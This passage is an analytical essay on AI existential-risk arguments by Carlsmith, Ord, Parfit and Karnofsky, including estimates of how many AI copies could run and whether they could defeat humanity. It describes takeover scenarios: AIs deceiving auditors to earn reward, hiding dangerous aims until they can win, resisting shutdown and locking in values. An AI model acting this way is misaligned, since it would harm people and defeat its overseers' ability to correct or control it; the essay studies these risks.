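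Another participant pointed out that bargaining can fail when the sides disagree about who would win. If the AI systems think they have a 99 percent chance and the humans think they have a 50 percent chance, the AI systems will want nearly everything and the humans will want half. In a simple model, the losses from war would have to reach 49 percent of everything at stake before any deal could satisfy both.

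People alive today would have reason to fear even a takeover in which the AI systems preferred to trade at first. Trade protects those who have something to sell or could put up a damaging fight. Once AI systems could make everything themselves and win any war easily, human comfort would depend entirely on what they happened to value. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that they stopped caring about people, the chance of this within fifty years would be about 40 percent. The nurse's comfort lasts by assumption, but people living through a real takeover would have no such assurance.

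### Carlsmith's sixth premise

Carlsmith treats the claim that disempowerment would be bad as a separate premise, the last of six in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true. He chose 2070 as his cut-off partly because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right.

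| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it. | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it. | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
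| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless. | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The last premise lowers the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is tiny compared with Carlsmith's other uncertainties. His total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent when he tried low and high figures for all the premises. He raised his overall estimate in 2022 but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

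The moral question still matters. It barely changes the total because Carlsmith was already 95 percent sure of the answer, and he said that he hadn't thought about this premise very much. A reader who expects AI rule to turn out well might give the premise 20 percent, and the total would fall to about 1.1 percent. The chance of disempowerment would still be 5.4 percent, but this reader would think that disempowerment was probably nothing to dread.

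Carlsmith's sixth premise also doesn't work for someone who gives the far future no weight. He puts the probability that disempowerment would be catastrophic for the potential value of civilization's future at 95 percent. To pass the removal test, he would need a different premise, that disempowerment would be terrible for people alive at the time and their children. Carlsmith gives no probability for that premise, but someone who put it at 50 percent and kept his other figures would get an overall risk of 2.7 percent.

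He does consider why AI rule might turn out well. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same values because those values are right. Carlsmith doubts this, because if you train an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, even once it understands what people mean by "ought".

Carlsmith also doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build. Some of those systems may deserve moral concern, and sharing power with them might turn out to be right. He objects to having this forced on humanity before people understand the choice. The nurse could make the same objection on her own behalf. But Carlsmith also worries that people will choose badly among paths into the future, and they lose less by choosing badly if the far future matters less.

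### Peace, 99 percent dead and everyone dead

Ord's definition builds on a comparison by his teacher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", as The New York Review of Books recounts.

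With today's population of about eight billion, the war that kills 99 percent would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths. If only people now alive count, the first loss is 99 times worse than the second. Parfit thought the second was worse because the 80 million survivors could rebuild, and humanity might survive for a very long time.

The contrast is even starker with AI. Imagine one AI that kills 99 percent of humanity before the survivors destroy it and rebuild, and another that kills nobody but keeps people on Earth forever, in comfort, like the nurse and her descendants. By Ord's definition, only the second has caused an existential catastrophe. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive would find the first, which killed 7.92 billion of them, far worse. Ord doesn't say that existential catastrophes are the only terrible events, but his definition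 is a poor guide to which takeovers people now alive should fear most.

In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about ordinary people. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only a minority chose the difference between most people dying and everyone dying.

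Other groups answered altered versions of the question. More participants thought the difference between losing most and losing all was greater when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. The same happened when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and when they read that survivors would have a very long future that was far better than life today.

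Parfit's guess was therefore right, at least for these participants. Without a prompt, most of them seem to have thought mainly about the deaths. But the answers to the sterilization question suggest that many people also care about humanity continuing, and that thinking about billions of deaths distracts them from this. The answers about a very long future support Parfit less than they appear to, because the researchers told those participants that this future would be wonderful, which nobody deciding what to do about AI can be sure of. A survey also measures only what people value, so it can't settle whether they are right.

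### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile Torres classifies views about extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that going extinct would cause. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards. Parfit and Ord hold further-loss views. Torres also describes a smaller group who think the world would be better without humans, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

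Some philosophers would regret losses other than the absence of trillions of happy people, such as the end of music and jokes, or science left forever unfinished. A person could share these regrets without accepting anything like Ord's calculations about the galaxy.

In one of Torres's examples, an AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and about 120 years later nobody is left. On an equivalence view, nothing about this is bad, because nobody has died early or acted against their will. On a further-loss view, it could still be a colossal tragedy. If the AI instead killed everyone with drones and engineered diseases, holders of both views would be horrified. Torres leans toward an equivalence view and doubts that AI will wipe us out, but thinks such a slaughter would be unimaginably terrible. The victims might also feel a particular despair at knowing that nobody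 would come after them.

Torres's categories are for extinction, but an AI takeover might leave people alive. Once humanity is extinct, nobody is left to be harmed by its absence, which is one reason someone might see nothing bad in the state of being extinct. After a takeover that people survive, billions of them could be harmed every day by living under the AI. Somebody with an equivalence view can therefore object to AI rule itself, as well as to any violence that brought it about. But they can object only to what AI rule does to the people living under it, not to the loss of the worlds that humanity never settles. The nurse's objection would be that she had lost her say in how she and her children are governed, and she might think that a small loss compared with her mother's cure.

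## The Most Important Century: digital people and a galaxy-wide civilization

Ord asks how much of humanity's future an AI could take away, while Karnofsky spends most of *The Most Important Century* on what that future might contain. He argues first that a galaxy-wide civilization is possible, then that it could come quickly, and finally that AI could start it.

### An empty galaxy

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky concludes that we live at an extraordinary time, because people will probably be able to settle other stars eventually and nobody else seems to have done so yet. A spacecraft travelling as fast as one people have already built would take about 1.4 billion years to reach the edge of the galaxy, and he thinks the real trip would take much less time. If settlement starts fairly soon, people alive today are among the first of an enormous number who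 will ever live.

Karnofsky knows that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and that suspicion kept him sceptical for years. He answers that the alternatives are strange too. Even if people didn't begin settling the galaxy for another 100,000 years, we would still be living right at the start, because 100,000 years takes up less than a hundredth of a millimetre on a one-metre chart of the universe's history. Settlement might also never happen, because space travel is too hard or because humanity will destroy itself first. Karnofsky gives these reasons together a probability of more than half, but he would find it odd to be nearly certain of them so soon after people built the first spacecraft.

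The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so the absence of any sign of other intelligent life is puzzling. Karnofsky favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that our species has already taken the hardest steps toward a galactic civilization. If astronomers found intelligent life elsewhere, he would be much more doubtful that we could build one, because whatever had stopped the others from spreading would probably stop us too.

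Karnofsky finds it hard to be confident whether filling the galaxy would be good or bad, since it might prevent other forms of life from ever emerging. His argument requires only a large difference between the best and worst ways it could go. This makes the argument easier to accept for people with a person-affecting view, because they can still dread a galaxy of miserable people.

For people alive today, though, a hundredth of a millimetre on the chart determines whether something could happen to them. The empty galaxy gives them no reason to worry about AI unless the change could also come soon.

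### From ideas to output to people

In *The Duplicator* (2021), Karnofsky imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies people. Copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna could take up physics and computer science while the original stayed with biology. The larger effect would be on economic growth.

In standard economic models, output depends on labor, capital such as machines, and productivity, meaning how much a given amount of labor and capital produces. People also have ideas that raise productivity. Karnofsky imagines two people who grow enough food for two. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so there is food for eight. The population grows to eight, and each person has an idea that raises the harvest by half. There is then enough food for 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205, people, who go on to have 205 ideas.

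Karnofsky thinks a loop like this made the world economy accelerate for thousands of years. Then people began to have fewer children as they got richer, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a few percent a year. Copying adults would restore the loop.

He gives a slower example as well. A hundred people produce 100 units a year. Every 10 units pay for one copy of somebody, and the hundred people have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5 percent. If the number of ideas keeps pace with the number of people, the economy grows like this:

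| Year | People, with copying | Output, with copying | Output if there are always 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 151 | 189 | 122 |
| 10 | 302 | 607 | 155 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 6,429 | 198 |

In year 16, output with copying more than doubles, to about 15,800 units.

These results depend on ideas staying easy to find. If the eight people's ideas had each added only 10 percent to the harvest, it would have fed 17 people instead of 205. Karnofsky accepts this, and says progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. He also accepts that economists disagree about whether history fits the pattern. The loop must eventually stop because matter and energy are limited. Before then, he thinks, the economy could double every year or even every month.

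Even today's growth can't last on Karnofsky's timescale. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size after 10,000 years, a multiple far larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in August 2021 that if growth is now slowing for good, we live at the end of the fastest growth there will ever be.

### Digital people

Nobody can build a Duplicator, but Karnofsky thinks software could do the same job. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) describes a digital person as a computer simulation that reacts to everything as a particular human would. Karnofsky compares it to the footballer Jerry Rice in a video game that becomes more realistic every year, until the simulated Rice jokes with his children and files his taxes. A digital person could hold a job by email and video call, or work through a robot.

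Karnofsky believes that such simulations would be conscious. In a Q&A in Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, he imagines replacing one of his neurons with an electronic device that receives and sends exactly the same signals. His behaviour would not change, so he could never remark that his thoughts had become less vivid. If surgeons then replaced every other neuron in the same way, he would have an electronic brain and still have noticed nothing. The thought experiment shows that a perfect simulation of Karnofsky would insist that it was conscious, though a sceptic can reply that it would insist on this whether or not it was true.

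If the sceptic is right, the stakes are lower, but Karnofsky points out that digital people would still do most of the world's work and determine what life was like for everyone else.

Digital people could do more than the Duplicator's copies. They might think thousands or millions of times faster than we do. Anyone unsure about meditation could have a copy try it for several years and then ask whether it had helped. Digital people could also settle space more easily than we could, because they could live wherever there was energy and material for computers.

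Digital people would live in software, and whoever controlled that software would have enormous power. A digital person who controlled it could live without hunger, illness or violence. One who belonged to a server's owner might have to work without pay, and the owner could copy them and experiment on the copies. Karnofsky therefore thinks that a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that its first years could permanently determine which.

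Karnofsky expects digital people to quickly become the strongest political and military force, simply because there would be so many of them and they would think so fast. He thinks that if they stayed on good terms with biological humans, those humans could expect practically unlimited medicine, including a cure for ageing.

This makes the removal test harder to apply. A woman born in 2000 and cured of ageing in 2060 might still be alive in 10,000 years. On Karnofsky's premises, some people already born may live into the far future, and they would have a selfish reason to care whether a tyrant ruled it. Karnofsky calls digital immortality "small potatoes" beside the other effects, but the possibility gives even someone who cares only about people now alive a reason to care about some of what happens after 2150.

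### AI that does the research

Neuroscientists are nowhere near simulating a human brain. Karnofsky thought digital people might come within decades anyway, because AI could take over the research. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), he called this kind of AI PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It could be one system or many, and worse than people at plenty of other things, as long as it could do everything people do to advance science and technology.

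He thought developers might be able to build such AI with methods they already had. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and adjusting its network after each win or loss. Developers could similarly train some systems to write scientific papers and others to judge whether a paper was original or contained mistakes, then use the second group to train the first. Once AI could do all the research work, copies of it would replace people in the loop. They would find cheaper ways to run more copies, which would in turn find even cheaper ways.

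PASTA might also develop goals that nobody intended. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a system gets a positive signal in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, because this often goes with advancing technology. It ends up pursuing electric power for its own sake, and its makers don't notice until it has become very capable. He wrote that PASTA could lead to human extinction, through engineered diseases or armies of robots, but he did not argue this at length until 2022.

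A week later, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he gave more than a 10 percent chance of PASTA or something close to it by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He could draw on several estimates, which Cold Takes also summarized.

| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| The cost of training an AI as big as a human brain | over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
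| Only the effort people have made so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | 50% | 67% |

The survey was the 2016 one that Ord had used. The estimate based only on effort starts from the old puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is how often it has risen before. In the simplest answer, if something has failed to happen for *n* years, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers had been trying to build human-level AI for 65 years, since 1956, so the formula gives a 15/81 chance of success in the following 15 years, or about 19 percent. The report that Karnofsky cites adapts this formula and gets 8 percent. He took the result to show that the idea of PASTA this century would not take overwhelming evidence to be credible.

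The first date he gives is now ten years away. AI already does part of the research, including original mathematics such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture that Ord discussed with Wiblin, but PASTA would have to do all of it, from choosing the questions to designing the experiments.

Even full automation might not cause an explosion. Copies of an AI need computer chips much as the people in Karnofsky's illustration need food. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, nobody knows what happens to the pace of research when AI talent far exceeds the computing power available to it. Progress could fizzle out or become extremely fast.

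### Two meanings of "most important"

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* gives two senses of his series title. In the first, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, and so their last chance to shape what replaces them. In the second, whatever replaces them also locks in its values across the galaxy for billions of years, which would make this the most important century for all intelligent life there.

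If something like PASTA is developed this century, he gives the first at least a 50 percent chance and the second at least 25 percent. Multiplying these by his two-thirds chance of PASTA by 2100 gives about one in three and one in six. Overall, he puts the chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" at 15 to 30 percent.

The first sense is only about humans. Karnofsky says the most important century for chimpanzees may have been one in which humans were starting to emerge. But humans emerged so slowly that no single chimpanzee can have lost much as a result. In his version of our own replacement, humans could stop running the world between a person's birth and middle age.

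### How lock-in could work, and Hanson's objection

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky considers why the many emperors who wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever all failed. They died, later generations had different ideas, they couldn't watch everyone, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Digital rulers and their subjects need not age, and whoever ran the server could see everything that happened on it. The software could keep spare copies of anything important and restore whatever had changed, or reset the whole society if a religion the rulers opposed began to spread.

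A society would also have to choose lock-in only once, even after centuries of rejecting it, because the choice could never be reversed. For digital people, those centuries could fit into little calendar time. At a thousand times human speed, they would live through 20,000 years of history between 2080 and 2100.

Robin Hanson, the economist whose book *The Age of Em* inspired much of Karnofsky's post on digital people, objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias. According to Karnofsky, Hanson argued that competition between societies would keep the world changing. A government that controlled everything within its borders might still have to adapt because a rival could attack it.

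Karnofsky agrees that this might happen, but gives three reasons why it might not. A country that develops PASTA even a few months before any other might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and soon have no rivals. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He doesn't say how likely any of these is, and the first depends on explosive growth that nobody has yet seen.

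His better reply is that endless competition could also have predictable results. If the societies that work hardest and copy themselves fastest crowd out the rest, beings who do little except work will fill the galaxy. He reads Hanson as expecting something like this, with a population so large that nearly everyone must work almost all the time to survive.

He also describes a third future, in which people deliberately keep the world free and varied. He thinks this century is still the most important if it determines whether we get lock-in, ruthless competition or freedom. This makes his claim very hard to refute, since any of the three outcomes would support it. His claim also assumes that a free galaxy would stay free. If people in the year 5000 could still choose lock-in, they would have as much at stake as we do.

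People alive today would feel that kind of competition long before anyone reached another star. If running a digital accountant cost $2 an hour, few human accountants could charge much more.

### Taking lock-in away

Karnofsky himself tests his argument without lock-in, in a version he calls "most important century" minus "lock-in". He supposes that lock-in is impossible but keeps everything else. In this scenario, PASTA still arrives this century, science and technology explode, and digital people, misaligned AI or something similar runs the world. Nobody can predict the billions of years that follow. He thinks this would still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition, and that most of the spirit of his argument survives. He thinks a more serious weakness is that AI might not change the world very quickly, or very much.

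He is right that the change would still be momentous, but it is less clear how much our choices would matter without lock-in. He dismisses the influence of past centuries on the post-human future because their effects were "highly chaotic and unpredictable". If the billions of years after PASTA are also unpredictable, most of what we decide now will eventually stop mattering too. A law protecting digital people in 2060 might help those who lived in the next few centuries but make no difference a million years later. The main exception is extinction, because if misaligned AI killed everyone, later upheavals would be unlikely to bring humans back.

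Karnofsky's test also removes much less than giving the far future no weight would. It removes the permanence but keeps a vast population of post-human minds, whose lives could go well or badly for as long as our influence lasted. Those minds are a large part of why he cares. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he writes that far more persons will live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, so the long run matters more if all persons matter equally, though he adds that "Maybe it doesn't matter more for me and my loved ones".

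Leaving those later minds out of the argument doesn't change Karnofsky's factual claims. PASTA is as likely as before, and so is a world that humans no longer run. He says much less about whether that world would be bad for people now alive. He thinks it might cure them of ageing or wipe them out, but the series gives no probability for either, so a reader who wanted to compare AI safety with a malaria charity would have no figures to use.

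Some of the digital people would be hard to classify. If PASTA arrived in 2050, there might be billions of them by 2060. They would live at the same time as today's schoolchildren but would not yet exist when people have to decide about AI. The removal test would leave most of them out. Someone who cares about everybody living this century would have to count them, and they might outnumber biological humans.

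Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours how his concern for others had widened. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that help people in poor countries at low cost, and he was drawn to bed nets that could prevent malaria for $5 each. He first cared about people on the other side of the world, then about people who haven't been born, and then about digital people. A donor who took only the first of these steps would still buy bed nets after reading the 2021 series, unless something else persuaded them that AI threatened the families who use the nets.

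### Caution and competition

In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky ranks the ways the transition could go, from worst to best:

1. **Misaligned AI.** AI systems spread through space in pursuit of their own goals and push humans aside or kill them.
2. **Adversarial technological maturity.** Countries with very advanced technology race to copy themselves and expand, or go to war. One digital dictator might end up in control of much of the galaxy.
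3. **Negotiation and governance.** Countries agree in advance on limits, for instance on how many digital people each may create and where.
4. **Reflection.** The world puts off every irreversible step while people work out together what they want from the future. Ord calls this the "Long Reflection".

Karnofsky treats the order as rough and notes that a race could be worse than misaligned AI if someone who enjoyed inflicting suffering won it.

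The order changes more if the far future has no weight. An AI that took over the galaxy and left people on Earth in comfort would be far better for them than a war fought with weapons that PASTA designed. The case for reflection changes less than one might expect. Reflection after PASTA might do people now alive very little harm, because doctors could use the new medicines while everyone else debated whether to settle the galaxy. Delaying PASTA itself would hold back those medicines, so it would help people now alive only if it reduced the risk of disaster enough to outweigh that loss.

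Karnofsky contrasts two frames for deciding what to do. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people build PASTA too hastily, so governments should build trust with each other and investors should stop pouring money into AI. In the "competition" frame, who gets PASTA first matters most, so people should help the country or company they trust most to move faster. People using different frames could therefore disagree about whether a grant to an AI company is reckless or essential.

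He takes both seriously, but fears that people will give competition too much weight. They enjoy helping the good side win, and are too sure which side that is. Speeding up AI is also exciting and profitable, and a hostile government is easier to fear than a badly designed machine.

Which frame makes more sense depends largely on how hard it is to keep AI from becoming misaligned, and in 2021 the people who had thought most about this disagreed. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that misalignment would drastically worsen the future below 5 percent, and others put it above 95 percent. He therefore recommended things that both camps could support, such as alignment research and helping governments become more humane and thoughtful. He doubted that money alone would do much, and wrote that even $1 trillion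 sent to the right place would not let us all relax.

Both frames apply even if humanity never spreads across the galaxy. People now alive could die because a company was careless with PASTA, or spend the rest of their lives under a dictator who got it first.

### Is this century so special?

MacAskill's paper *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* raises a general doubt about claims like Karnofsky's, because most centuries can't be the most important one. In Karnofsky's version of the argument, humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

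Karnofsky says this came close to his own biggest reason for doubt. He replies that we already know our century is not typical. If civilization has billions of years ahead of it, we live very near the beginning, when its course is easiest to change. Suppose it will start to spread across the galaxy within the next 100,000 years. That is 1,000 centuries, so before looking at any evidence about AI, the chance that it starts in this one is about 1 in 1,000.

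The strength of evidence needed depends on the starting probability. To raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to Karnofsky's 15 to 30 percent, the evidence must be roughly 180 to 430 times as likely if this is the most important century than if it isn't. If the starting probability is 1 in 10 million, it must be about two to four million times as likely.

Karnofsky is right to reject the lowest figure, since nobody who knows how early we live should treat us as a random sample from billions of years. His point that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history is weaker evidence, because someone in 1900 could have said much the same and wrongly concluded that the galaxy's fate was about to be settled. AI sets this century apart, and the evidence from AI is much stronger now than when he wrote.

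More upheavals might also follow. Karnofsky jokes that the first complex animals could have claimed to live in the most important eon, and that a digital person in 2080 might claim to live in the most important decade. If nine more changes as large as PASTA lie ahead, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one that determines how things turn out, this century's has only a 10 percent chance.

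None of this should reassure anyone who is worried about people now alive. MacAskill's doubt is about how our century compares with all the others, and it grows stronger the longer the future lasts. Whether AI will kill people in 2050 doesn't depend on how many centuries come afterwards, so the danger can be urgent even if this isn't the most important century.

### A claim that shifts

Some readers have complained that they can't tell exactly what Karnofsky is claiming. He never says how to measure the importance of a century, so nobody can show that another one matters more. He gives the title two meanings, calls it a "wake-up call", and says he would still think the general idea of the series "importantly right" if the title turned out to be wrong.

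Karnofsky's probabilities are a partial answer, because they are about events that either will happen or won't. In 2100 people will be able to say whether AI has automated science and whether humans still run the world. But his wording of the final step varies. In one post, whatever runs the world will be *able* to create a stable civilization across the galaxy. In another, it creates one and locks in its values. He gives the same odds for both, although a society that could lock in its values might decide not to.

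The complaint mainly weakens the title's claim. The practical claims don't depend on that claim, because they don't require comparing centuries. Someone might expect PASTA by 2045, think that humans will stay in charge and doubt that anyone will ever leave the solar system. By either of Karnofsky's definitions, this person doesn't believe that we live in the most important century, but they would still have good reason to ask who will control PASTA and whether it will help somebody design a plague.

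## Karnofsky's 2022 argument that AI could defeat all of humanity

The 2021 series gave a donor who buys bed nets little reason to switch to AI. Karnofsky came closer to giving one in June 2022, when he opened his sequel series with *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes. He claims only that AI systems could defeat the whole human race, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he argues for this without mentioning the galaxy or digital people. AI that merely manipulated people or left them less informed would not count as defeating them.

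Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AI systems would want to fight. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and then to consider who would win.

### Several hundred million copies

Earlier writers had usually started from superintelligence. Bostrom imagined an AI so much more intelligent than people that it could invent new weapons and out-plan anyone who tried to stop it. Karnofsky thinks this might happen, but his argument requires only AI that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He worries about how many such AIs there could be.

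Training an AI takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who estimated the computing needs of human-level AI by comparing it with the brain. He assumed that the first such AI arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations to train, and needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years of running time. If training took a year, the same computers could then run about 317 million copies at once for a year. That is more than 1,000 times Google's staff and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

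Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. There might soon be billions of them, many with the skills of a highly paid scientist or financial trader. He compares them to a fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. We would worry about those people even if they could not come to Earth.

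### The estimate in 2026

Karnofsky's estimate of the running cost has held up well. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI was producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would use about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million workers. But OpenAI's model GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

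OpenAI's hardware could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, so each of those 7 million workers would use roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations a second during working hours. Karnofsky had assumed 10¹⁴, only twice as many. Because the range is so wide, the close match is partly luck, but his figure was reasonable.

The amount of computation Karnofsky assumed for training is much further from anything developers are known to have used. When Epoch AI summarized the field, the largest training run on record was Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of his figure. Training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would reach his figure in four to five years. If developers reach human-level AI with a smaller training run, the danger comes sooner but the first wave of copies is smaller.

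| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |

The last figure is roughly the workforce of Google, which nobody expects to conquer the world.

Karnofsky also assumed that the developer would use its training computers to run copies of the AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* found this odd for an AI that is supposed to improve itself, because a company that wanted its AI to design a better one would need many of those computers for experiments and for training the successor.

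But companies have since built a lot of hardware just to run AI for their customers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate, its 7 million digital workers would become 300 million by the spring of 2028. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computers companies were building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Karnofsky also expected copies to keep getting cheaper, and by the measure in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The world's AI hardware as a whole could therefore plausibly run several hundred million copies, even if no single training run ever reaches 10³⁰.

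The assumption that one AI can do nearly everything a remote worker can is not yet true. Epoch AI's digital workers can do only the tasks that AI already handles, and in October 2026 the group said that AI could not yet automate AI research.

### Would they try, and would they win?

Karnofsky thinks anyone who accepts that AI could defeat humanity should already be worried. He writes that very few things could end civilization if they tried, so people who are about to create another one should ask why it *wouldn't* be dangerous.

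This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The French army could probably overthrow the French government. People in France don't worry about a coup, because they know a lot about what soldiers want and how the army chooses its officers. Nobody understands the goals of AI systems nearly as well, so Karnofsky is right to ask for more reassurance, but he still needs a reason to expect an attack.

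He took this up in later posts, which he summarizes in a guide on Cold Takes. *Why Would AI "Aim" to Defeat Humanity?* argues that training by trial and error could produce AIs that deceive people and seek to disempower them. For example, if a company rewards an AI bookkeeper whenever the auditors find no mistakes, hiding a mistake earns the same reward as correcting it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that testing might not reveal the problem, since an AI with dangerous aims might look safe to its makers. *How We Could Stumble Into AI Catastrophe* describes how well-meaning developers could see warning signs and still release unsafe systems because there is so much money to be made.

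People could try to switch the computers off, but Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs would find a way to protect itself, probably with help from human allies. He also doesn't count on early warnings, because AIs might stay quiet until they see a chance of winning, as rebels in a civil war often do.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the AIs would cooperate. Rival companies own the hardware that Epoch AI counted, and their systems do different work for different customers. If 50 million AIs rebelled and 250 million kept working for people, the loyal ones would outnumber the rebels five to one. Karnofsky correctly replies that a balance of power between companies would not protect us if AIs in general had different goals from ours and were willing to work together, but those are large assumptions.

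He has since used the same arithmetic to explain how things could go well. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he suggested that human-level AIs might do thousands of years' worth of alignment research in a few months, and that safe AIs might keep dangerous ones in check by outnumbering them. By his 2022 figures, all the copies together would do about 26 million years of work in a month. That helps only if the copies doing the research can be trusted, or at least can't yet sabotage it.

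### Neither superintelligence nor a long future

In 2023 Karnofsky told Wiblin that he could make "the entire case" for extreme concern even if AI never became smarter than a human. Sceptics who doubt that intelligence alone brings power, or who think "superintelligence" is too vague to reason about, would therefore still need to show that copies of a human-level AI couldn't cooperate, wouldn't want to fight or would lose.

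Karnofsky's argument also doesn't depend on what happens after the defeat. Everything it describes could happen within a few years of the first human-level AI, so the claim that humanity could lose passes the removal test.

Karnofsky's definition also makes it easier to say why losing would be bad. Ord's existential catastrophes include a takeover that leaves everyone comfortable, but people whom an AI kills or enslaves have suffered a terrible loss whatever happens in the next million years. It is less clear how bad containment would be. Karnofsky said in 2023 that it was "really unclear" whether a takeover would kill everyone, because an AI expanding through the galaxy might give up little by letting people have a nice life on one planet, as long as they couldn't interfere. He gives no odds for death, enslavement or containment, so readers can't tell how much of the danger he describes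 is a danger of death.

### Why he left global poverty

Karnofsky explains his change of career twice in the 2022 essay. Near the beginning, he says he now spends his time on speculative technologies, instead of proven ways to help people with low incomes, because the defeat of civilization is a real possibility and "the stakes are just that high". Someone who cared only about people alive today could give the same reason.

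At the end, he writes that AI might cause mass unemployment, spread propaganda or make other injustices worse. He considers these real concerns, but if they were the worst AI could do, he would probably still be working on global poverty. People who prepare for future problems often find that the problems never come or take an unexpected form, and civilization has proved robust, surviving two world wars without seeming close to collapse. If he is going to worry about something speculative, he wants it to be one of the dangers "that could matter for billions of years".

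Karnofsky argues that AI is dangerous by discussing computers, copies of AIs and who would win a conflict. He brings in the far future only when he argues that the danger should be a priority, where he considers how bad a danger must be to justify giving up a reliable way of doing good. He moves from unemployment to the loss of billions of years without considering the case in between, in which an AI kills eight billion people and nothing after them is given any weight.

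If an unstoppable asteroid were going to destroy the Earth in 2150, an AI that killed everyone in 2040 would still be vastly worse than one that put them out of work. Karnofsky might still have left global poverty work to prevent it, but his doubts about predicting the future would apply just as strongly, and the stakes would have to be large enough to outweigh them. The essay, like the 2021 series, has no figures that would settle this, so a reader who gives the far future no weight can agree with everything Karnofsky says about the danger and keep donating to bed net charities.

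### Speed, and his views since 2023

In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky put more weight on speed. He said that if AI spent a decade slightly below human ability, another at about human level and a third slightly above it, he "wouldn't really be that worried", because people could adapt gradually, and he would be tempted to work on other problems. But he expects the change to take months or years, and he admitted that most of what he says about AI makes little sense without this premise.

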